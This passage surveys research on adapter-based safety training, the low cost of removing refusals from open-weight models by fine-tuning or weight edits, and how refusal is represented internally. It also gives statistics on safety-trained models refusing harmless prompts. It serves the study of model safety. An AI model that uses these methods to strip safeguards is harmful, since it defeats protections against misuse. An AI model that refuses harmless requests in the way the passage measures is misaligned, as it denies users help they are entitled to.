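Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that safety training with adapters worked very well on such models. They wanted to avoid the many expensive runs needed to find a good mixture of refusals and ordinary conversations, so they trained the adapters only on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. For comparison, they fully fine-tuned the same models on those examples alone, and again with 12,000 general examples added.

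The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all as percentages. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen attack success | Qwen MMLU | Qwen MATH-500 | Llama attack success | Llama MMLU | Llama MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
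| Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, refusals and general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, refusals only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Full, DPO on safety data | 15.95 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 6.45 | 11.83 | 45.8 |
| Adapter, DPO on safety data | 29.40 | 70.20 | 71.6 | 11.15 | 54.40 | 46.2 |

For both models, the refusal-trained adapter did better in safety and mathematics than full fine-tuning on mixed data. This comparison used fairer learning rates. Mou and colleagues set the rate at 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for the adapters, because they had seen higher rates cause severe forgetting in full fine-tuning.

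Llama's MMLU score of 9.34% is well below the 25% or so that guessing would earn on a four-choice exam. Mou and colleagues mark an answer as correct only if it begins with the right letter, and when they read the outputs of models fully fine-tuned on safety data alone, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Most of the drop in Llama's score probably came from failing to answer, a problem the adapter avoided.

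The patches also lowered ability scores somewhat. On Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 56.70% to 7.15%, but MMLU fell from 56.8% to 53.4%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model tested, attack success fell from 29.55% to 6.10% and MATH-500 fell from 74.8% to 71.0%, a bigger loss than on the 7B version. Full fine-tuning on mixed data did worse on both measures, with 14.50% attack success and 65.4% on MATH-500.

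Preference training was less successful. DPO through an adapter preserved the models' abilities but reduced successful attacks by only about a quarter on Qwen and two fifths on Llama, less than full fine-tuning with DPO. Google's comparison of RLHF methods found no such general weakness in adapters, so the settings may partly explain the result. Still, the evidence for adapters as safety patches comes mainly from supervised training on refusals.

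These results are hard to reconcile with the failure that Xue and Mirzasoleiman report on an instruction-tuned model. The two teams used different learning rates and different training data. Mou and colleagues used varied responses written by GPT-4 and in some cases edited by people, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used brief refusals with one fixed thought. Neither team tested which difference matters, but success on three model families is good reason to doubt that adapters spare only reasoning.

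Mou and colleagues also simulated repeated patching, since developers usually alternate between searching for new attacks and training against them. They split the 15 jailbreak types in their data into three groups and introduced one group per round. Attack success on Qwen fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, while its MATH-500 score fell by one point in total. On Llama, attack success fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, and MMLU fell by 0.8 points. A single adapter trained on all the data at once was more effective, reaching 7.80% on Qwen and 0.45% on Llama, but developers can't train on attacks that haven't been found yet.

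The comparison run used full fine-tuning with DPO, and Llama's MMLU score dropped by about eight points in the third round. That run changed both the training method and the number of trainable parameters, so the drop can't be attributed to full fine-tuning alone. The attacks also came from a fixed list, while real attackers would adapt to each patch, as Mou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether orthogonality explains the result

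Mou and colleagues explain the low cost geometrically. They split the original matrix W₀ and the update ΔW into pieces, as in the work on intruder dimensions, keep the eight strongest input directions v of each, and compute

similarity = largest value of vᵢ(ΔW) · vⱼ(W₀)

over all 64 pairs. Each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Adapters usually scored below 0.1, and full fine-tuning generally scored above 0.4. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, an input that lies entirely along the original model's main directions passes through the update without effect. The safety patch would then respond only to other inputs.

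Other measurements fit this account. In most layers, the adapters changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but they shifted the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Adapters trained on finance or programming data overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage to general ability.

But a similarity below 0.1 is less remarkable than it sounds, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values would be around 0.04. Full fine-tuning's high overlap is the unusual result. The measure also covers only eight of the thousands of input directions that a weight matrix normally uses. No update can be orthogonal to all of them, so some interference is still possible.

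Shuttleworth and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar geometry, because the intruder dimensions they found cause forgetting. Both findings can be true. A new direction may do little harm when it is weak or when ordinary inputs rarely activate it, so orthogonality alone isn't enough to determine whether an adapter is harmless.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran a more direct test by making updates more orthogonal to see whether reasoning improved. They either penalized overlap during training or removed the overlapping part of the adapter before merging it. The second method did somewhat better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test, and slightly worse on the other. They call the gains "modest yet inconsistent". If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, removing it should have helped more.

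The stronger claim, that safety occupies a separate part of the weights, has not held up well. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested it on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics or on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new update along those directions helped mathematics more than keeping a random part of the same size, but it also made harmful training more effective. Removing those directions from an update trained on mixed data reduced both harm and usefulness. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions. An adapter that avoids a model's strongest existing directions has therefore not necessarily found a part of the weights reserved for safety.

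### Restoring refusals that later training suppressed

The methods so far teach refusal from examples. In the NeurIPS 2025 paper *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that many reasoning models can already refuse and only need help to start. Their first evidence is that a safety reminder in the prompt makes such models refuse more, though it also lowers their math scores. They then switched off the parts of the network most active on reasoning problems, except those also important for safe responses. This made the models much safer, while switching off a random 20% had no such effect.

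Their method, SafeReAct, uses the pruned model as a guide:

1. It runs harmful prompts through the pruned model, with a safety reminder attached, and records the activations.
2. It trains rank-16 adapters on every fifth layer of the full model, so that its activations on the same prompts, without the reminder, move towards the recorded ones.
3. A second loss term keeps activations on about 1,000 reasoning examples close to the original model's.

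Training the adapters takes 300 steps on one GPU and requires no written refusals. On a 14B reasoning model, harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 23% to 0%, while accuracy stayed at 94% on GSM8K and went from 85% to 84% on MATH-500. A medical model's harmful answers fell from 66% to 6% on the same benchmark, and its score on a medical exam dropped three points. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench results to choose how much to prune, which favors their method on that benchmark. Harmful answers also fell to 0% or 1% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, for all four reasoning models in the main comparison.

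One result from the same experiments fits poorly with the low-rank explanation. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on SafeChain, a set of about 50,000 safety examples with long written reasoning. On an 8B model, this low-rank training still caused a safety tax, with GSM8K accuracy dropping from 88% to 63% even though the training mix included reasoning data.

### Training data and over-refusal

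Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss of reasoning ability after safety training to examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Such examples usually come from another model or from people, so Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite them in its own words before training. On s1.1-7B, full fine-tuning with the original refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten refusals, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and average safety was still 96.3%. In a 32B version, reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

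They then tried quantized LoRA at rank 16. Training on rewritten data raised safety from 38.3% to 98.7% and raised reasoning slightly, to 59.2%. When the adapter was trained on the original refusals, its scores on all three refusal tests were identical to the untrained model's. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had succeeded with essentially the same refusals and a rank-1 adapter, but their learning rate was five times higher, so the failed adapter may have learned too slowly. The best result came from combining an adapter with data in the model's own style, and neither explanation of the safety tax accounts for all the results.

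Adapters may not preserve a model's abilities any better than full fine-tuning when the training method itself does little damage. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that applying its safety training through rank-128 adapters instead of full fine-tuning changed attack success and general accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning scores don't measure. In an experiment much like the rank-1 one, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3 models on the same kind of short refusals. It also measured refusals on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. The figures are percentages before and after training.

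| Model | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT prompts) | Harmless prompts refused | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66.5 → 11.8 | 5.2 → 83.6 | 45.0 → 40.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.1 → 5.8 | 1.2 → 61.6 | 64.9 → 64.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.3 → 3.2 | 0.8 → 32.0 | 74.5 → 74.3 |

On the two larger models, the adapters preserved reasoning almost perfectly, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman would predict, but they also made the models refuse a third to three fifths of the harmless prompts. A mathematics test can't detect this, because mathematics problems don't sound dangerous. Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues report a comparable over-refusal rate for their adapters, so their claims to have preserved general ability are incomplete. Li and colleagues did test SafeReAct on XSTest and found that refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most two points, but they counted refusals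 by matching stock phrases.

Better training data can remove most of the problem. Lee and colleagues had each model write its own refusals, by instructing it to refuse, and its own answers to harmless requests. After training on this data, the 1.7B model refused only 2.0% of the harmless prompts. It scored 64.4% on reasoning, and its rate of harmful answers was 9.6%.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried a harder task that requires more judgement, training Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same politics. A rank-32 adapter trained only on refusals cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, and raised refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of similar requests to the training data, one to refuse and one to answer, helped the model tell them apart. On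 new pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Even in this task, the right answer amounts to refusing or complying. None of these experiments trains a model to be honest, admit uncertainty or weigh competing interests, which may take more than a rank-1 update. The adapter experiments also don't cover large models. The biggest had 32 billion parameters, the most that Li and colleagues could fit on one 80 GB GPU. SafeReAct cut harmful answers from 23% to 2% on one model of that size and from 27% to 3% on another, but the published 32B results don't include reasoning scores, so the evidence that adapters spare reasoning only covers models with up to 14 billion parameters.

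## The case that adapters make safety training easy to remove

The experiments above trained adapters on open-weight models, and anyone with the same files can use the same method to remove a model's safety training. Starting in 2023, researchers, mostly at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how much this costs. They concluded that safety training does not prevent deliberate misuse once a model's weights are public.

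### Why the price matters

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues explain that a developer that runs its own model can limit misuse by filtering inputs and outputs and by fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests. Filtering stops working when people run their own copies, which leaves safety training as the only safeguard. Gade and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be at least as good at removing refusals as at adding them, because jailbreaks had already shown that a safety-trained model keeps the abilities it declines to use.

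This alone wouldn't make safety training useless on public weights, because it would still stop most people if removing it took a large budget and a specialist team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but focuses on highly motivated ones. How far safety training holds those users back depends on how much it costs to remove.

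Two other considerations make the low price of removing safeguards more worrying. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* stresses that publication is irreversible. A developer can't recall a model that later proves dangerous, so its safeguards also have to withstand techniques invented after release. The second consideration is that only one person has to pay for the fine-tuning. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, notes that the finished adapter is a file of less than 100 MB, which others can attach to their own copies of the model.

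### The price in 2023 and 2024

Gade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B to remove its safeguards for less than $200. The original model refused 99.0% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, and their version refused 2.1%. With three attempts at each instruction, it refused none. They detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which tends to overstate compliance. AdvBench also misses many kinds of misuse and is repetitive, since 24 of its 520 instructions are slightly reworded requests for how to build a bomb. They therefore wrote their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 prompts in seven categories of misuse. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The altered model complied with 99.5% of the prompts in most categories and with 90% of requests for hate speech.

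This first result may not have involved an adapter. Gade and colleagues write that they stayed under $200 without any parameter-efficient method, but Volkov, also at Palisade, later described the same project as quantized LoRA. If the original account is right, full fine-tuning can undo a mid-sized model's safety training for under $200, and adapters are not the source of the weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) also suggests that adapters are not the source, since full fine-tuning on benign data weakened refusals more than LoRA did.

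Adapters matter more for large models. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB of memory before activations, far more than a single GPU holds. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned a model of that size on one GPU with quantized LoRA. Their budget of under $200 covered GPU rental and training data, and they applied the method to Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and to Mixtral.

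The original 70B model refused 744 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts, and the adapted one refused 5. Adding 103 prompts about copyright, a subject the training had not covered, raised the adapted model's refusal rate only to 1.9%. These counts tend to understate the attack's success, because Lermen and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if either phrase-matching or a human reader identified it as one. Changing the weights was far more reliable than the simple jailbreak they tried on the original models, which still refused 35% to 55% of AdvBench instructions.

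Volkov also removed the safety training from Llama 3 in 2024. With quantized LoRA, this took five minutes and less than $0.50 on a rented GPU for the 8B model, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70B model. The shorter times in the paper's abstract, one minute and 30 minutes, come from newer methods. The 8B model took half an hour on a free cloud service.

In the table, the attack success rates for Llama 3 are ranges over six categories of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

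| Model | Source | Stated cost | Effect on refusals | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Gade and colleagues | Under $200 | Refusals 99.0% → 2.1% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Lermen and colleagues | Under $200 | Refusals 95% → 0.6% | MMLU 62% → 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Volkov | Under $0.50 | Attack success 0–23% → 86–97% | MMLU 58.0% → 57.5%, GSM8K 76.0% → 67.6% |
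| Llama 3 70B | Volkov | Under $2.50 | Attack success 6–40% → 91–100% | MMLU 72.3% → 74.3%, GSM8K 91.6% → 87.0% |

Volkov calls the loss of ability minimal. That is fair for most of the tests, but both models got worse at mathematics, the smaller one by eight points. He estimated the full scores from shortened versions of the benchmarks, so part of the drop may be noise.

The cost fell less than the drop from $200 to $2.50 suggests. The $200 is a ceiling on a whole project, including its data, while the $2.50 covers GPU time for a single run that reused training data from the two previous projects. Neither sum includes salaries. Volkov also describes a longer trend, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He got the 2022 figure by taking the 24 GPU-hours another team had needed to instruction-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, rather than to remove safeguards,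 and scaling them up to 65 billion parameters. The trend also reflects general progress, because it compares models of similar ability rather than similar size. Llama 3 8B scores about as well on MMLU as the first LLaMA did with 65 billion parameters.

The largest models will also cost more than a few dollars to fine-tune. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, several times the memory of the GPU that Volkov rented. The exact cost makes little difference to the argument, though, because $200 was already too low to stop anyone with a serious purpose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still cites that figure rather than the lower ones.

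Few people now dispute that a model's refusals can be removed. The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models "quickly and cheaply". The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers successfully tampered with all 21 popular open-weight models in one set of tests. Some removal methods don't need an adapter, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an almost complete absence of guardrails on models that had been through one such procedure.

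*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place, citing an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* takes the opposite view, that removing safeguards is "far cheaper and irreversible" when weights are public. The prices don't support "far cheaper", since the GPT-3.5 Turbo attack cost less than any of the paid runs above. Irreversibility is the better argument, because a provider can still withdraw a tuned model from its own service.

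### What safety training costs a developer

Gade and colleagues compared the $200 they spent with the cost of creating the model. Meta used 368,640 GPU-hours to pre-train Llama 2 13B, which comes to $552,960 at $1.50 an hour, or nearly 2,800 times as much. This comparison shows how much an attacker saves by starting from someone else's model, but it isn't evidence about the safety training.

The figures for Meta's own post-training are rougher. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, reports 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 1,418,091 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Gade and colleagues report that Meta hired over 350 people for the supervised stage of safety training alone. *The state of post-training in 2025*, an Interconnects blog post by a researcher who trains open models, gives a guess of $10 million to $20 million for all of Llama 2's post-training, and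 over $50 million for Llama 3.1's, with a team of about 200.

The guess for Llama 2 is plausible. The same post prices human preference data at about $5 to $20 per comparison, so the comparisons alone would have cost

1,418,091 × $5 ≈ $7.1 million

at the low end and $28.4 million at the high end. Another Interconnects post puts Meta's spending on preference data at $10 million to $20 million or more. Heavy spending on human judgement appears to be common across the industry. ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computation for training leading models. That estimate sets the revenue of labelling companies against the marginal training cost of a handful of models, so it is loose.

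If Llama 2's post-training cost $10 million, removing the refusals cost at most one fifty-thousandth as much. But much of that money went to training other than refusals. Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, but neither the total of 1.4 million comparisons nor the cost estimates show safety's share. The altered models also kept nearly all of the helpfulness that Meta had paid for, which is a large part of their appeal to an attacker.

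The costs of adding and removing refusals would look much closer in a comparison of single training runs. The adapters in the previous section added refusals with a few thousand examples or fewer, on similar hardware and probably for similar sums. The developer's extra expense comes from deciding which requests the model should refuse. Careless training on refusals makes a model turn away harmless requests too, and avoiding this takes well-chosen data and extensive testing. Someone who wants a model to comply with everything doesn't have to make that decision, and this difference would remain even if adapters made safety training as cheap as its removal.

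### Compliance and real help

This evidence does not show that an attacker gains much, because a model can comply with every harmful request and still give answers of little use. The Palisade studies measured compliance carefully but barely measured usefulness.

Gade and colleagues had one person rate each RefusalBench answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). The altered model's averages fell between moderately and very helpful, and in most categories it scored higher than a freely available "uncensored" version of Llama 2 13B. A lay reader can probably tell whether a scam email would work, but can only judge whether instructions for a weapon sound right. Gade and colleagues expected deception, harassment and disinformation to be the most harmful uses of Llama 2, but left open how much harm they would cause.

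Lermen and colleagues tested refusals and exam performance, then inferred the danger from what future models might do. They describe the scope for misuse of models of the time as limited. Volkov also acknowledges that attack success counts attempts to answer, so a model could score highly while producing gibberish. His evidence on quality is that the answers "look reasonably good to the naked eye".

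Volkov's results on copyrighted text help separate a model's willingness to try from its ability to succeed. HarmBench counts a request for such text as a success only if the model reproduces it correctly. The adapters did not improve the success rate, which fell from 27% to 17% for the 8B model and from 33% to 32% for the 70B model. This is an odd test of dangerous ability, since it depends on what the model has memorized, but it does show that removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it lacked.

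OpenAI tested the two claims separately before it released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first used reinforcement learning to reduce the 120-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, without hurting its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, thousands of times what Palisade spent.

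Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's gains in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It also did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by a point. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its threshold for giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

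The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training improved its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

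These results are the best evidence here against treating compliance as harm, though the biology tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and no novice tried to do anything with the model's help. OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because it used the results in deciding to release the model. It argued in part that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so one more would add little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step.

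How much help an attacker gets therefore depends mainly on the underlying model, and newer evidence about these models has strengthened the concern about easy removal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since OpenAI's tests. The UK AI Security Institute now puts them four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the institute's tests, open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed systems on specific hacking tasks and in simulated networks. Every model in OpenAI's study had scored zero on similar network tests without hints.

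## Why a small update can both add and remove refusals

Adapters of the same size can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to stop refusing them, and a training run costs about the same either way. This would make sense if refusal depended on a small part of the model's computation, because a small update could then switch refusals on or off without changing what the model knows. Studies of chat models' internals support much of this explanation, although refusal is more complicated than the first results suggested.

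### The refusal direction

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector x, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of such vectors. If r is a vector of length 1 along a concept's direction, the dot product r · x measures how strongly x expresses that concept.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the models' average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. When they removed the activations' component along the resulting direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added the direction to the activations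 on harmless instructions, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

The same change can be made permanent by editing the weights. The edit to each matrix has rank one, like the smallest possible adapter, but it requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Llama 3 70B's scores fell only slightly, from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and other models' scores on that test fell too. Some of the test's questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

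The change worked less well on some models. Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference. The system prompt gives little protection, because whoever runs an open-weight model chooses it, but the Llama 2 result suggests that the model had another way to reach a refusal. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

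Zhao and colleagues later found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place.

Refusal itself has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones in which every direction controlled refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative proportions. They also found independent directions, meaning that erasing one doesn't disturb another. This is stricter than being at right angles, because later layers can mix signals that start out perpendicular.

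Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. The directions for these kinds were clearly different, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But adding almost any one of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the refusals were worded. The effects of removing a direction varied more. The table shows the share of refusals that turned into answers in a test set that mixed the different kinds.

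| Model | Best direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a large component, while each has smaller parts of its own. Low-rank training can change a few directions nearly as easily as one, since even a rank-8 adapter can change eight directions in every matrix it adapts.

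### Safety-critical ranks in the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the same simplicity in the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces and measured how much each piece contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers. Fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, mattered for refusals alone. In a similar search over individual weights, they found about 3%. Removing one such set of ranks from the 7B model raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests to 71%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 58%.

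Wei and colleagues had to set aside the pieces that ordinary answers also needed. When they skipped that step and removed only the single rank most important for refusals, accuracy fell to 38%. A model evidently uses much of the same machinery to refuse and to write sensible text. This fits with the work of Ponkshe and colleagues, who looked for a part of the weights reserved for safety and did not find one.

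Freezing these few weights doesn't reliably protect refusal. Wei and colleagues tried it while fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary instructions. With ten training examples, freezing two thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 23%, but with 100 examples, the rate fell only from 94% to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. An update can therefore defeat refusal without changing the safety-critical ranks that refusal currently relies on.

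*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity instead of importance, meaning how strongly small changes to the weights would alter the probability of a given response. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction for refusals accounted for 49% of total sensitivity across the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for correct answers to science questions. After safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold for correct answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by about 10%.

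*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless training can remove refusals. In this theory, the first training steps are almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the loss gradually bends the path towards them. The theory assumes that the model is already highly sensitive along those directions when this training starts. Guo and colleagues found instead that safety training reduced sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, and that sensitivity rose again in the final layers only during later fine-tuning. Both accounts place the weakness in a few directions, but they differ on when it appears.

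### A two-dimensional example

A very small model shows how one update can add refusals and another remove them. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, the harmfulness of a request and its mathematical content. It produces a refusal score and a mathematics score, and the model refuses whenever the refusal score is above 1. Before safety training, the layer passes on the mathematics and ignores the harm:

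W = [0 0; 0 1]

The row before the semicolon produces the refusal score and the row after it produces the mathematics score. Safety training adds the rank-one matrix

S = [3 0; 0 0]

which responds only to harm and changes only the refusal score. A later update adds −S, which also has rank one. The table gives the refusal score followed by the mathematics score.

| Request | Input | W | W + S | W + S − S |
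|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mathematical | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmful and mathematical | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The mathematics score never changes, because the second row of S is zero. The refusal score for a purely mathematical request also stays at zero, because S responds only to the harm direction, which is at right angles to the mathematics direction. Mou and colleagues measured angles close to 90 degrees in refusal-trained adapters. The example also reproduces over-refusal. A technical question about killing a computer process might have the input (0.4, 1), since its wording sounds slightly harmful. Its refusal score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the model refuses it.

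The example leaves out most of the difficulty. Its model is given harmfulness as a number, whereas a real model has to work it out over many layers, from requests that people can word in countless ways. Refusal and mathematics use separate weights in the example, but in Llama 2 the weights for refusal and general ability overlapped heavily. The example also has only one route to a refusal, so it can't show fine-tuning bypassing that route. Its model makes a single decision, while a real one writes its answer a token at a time and could switch between answering and refusing partway through.

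### Refusals in the first few words

The order of the tokens matters because each one depends on those before it. If a harmful answer to a request x consists of the tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, its probability is

P(answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. The probability that the model finishes a harmful answer it has begun can stay near 1. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment and argue that the usual training methods encourage it. People who write example answers don't normally start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little training on what to do after a harmful opening.

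One experiment tested models that had received no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but only 2.1% when every answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could have a large effect just by teaching them to start one. The safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 7B begins 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its token probabilities differ from the base model's mostly in the first few positions.

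Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. In another version of the experiment, they added a penalty that kept token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the attack success rate only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that much of the refusal behaviour depends on the first few tokens of the response. The penalty doesn't protect a published model, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can leave it out.

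Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. Harmful fine-tuning still removed refusals from the retrained Llama 2, though less completely in several tests. Shallow safety training helps explain why so few updates can remove refusals, but it can't be the only reason.

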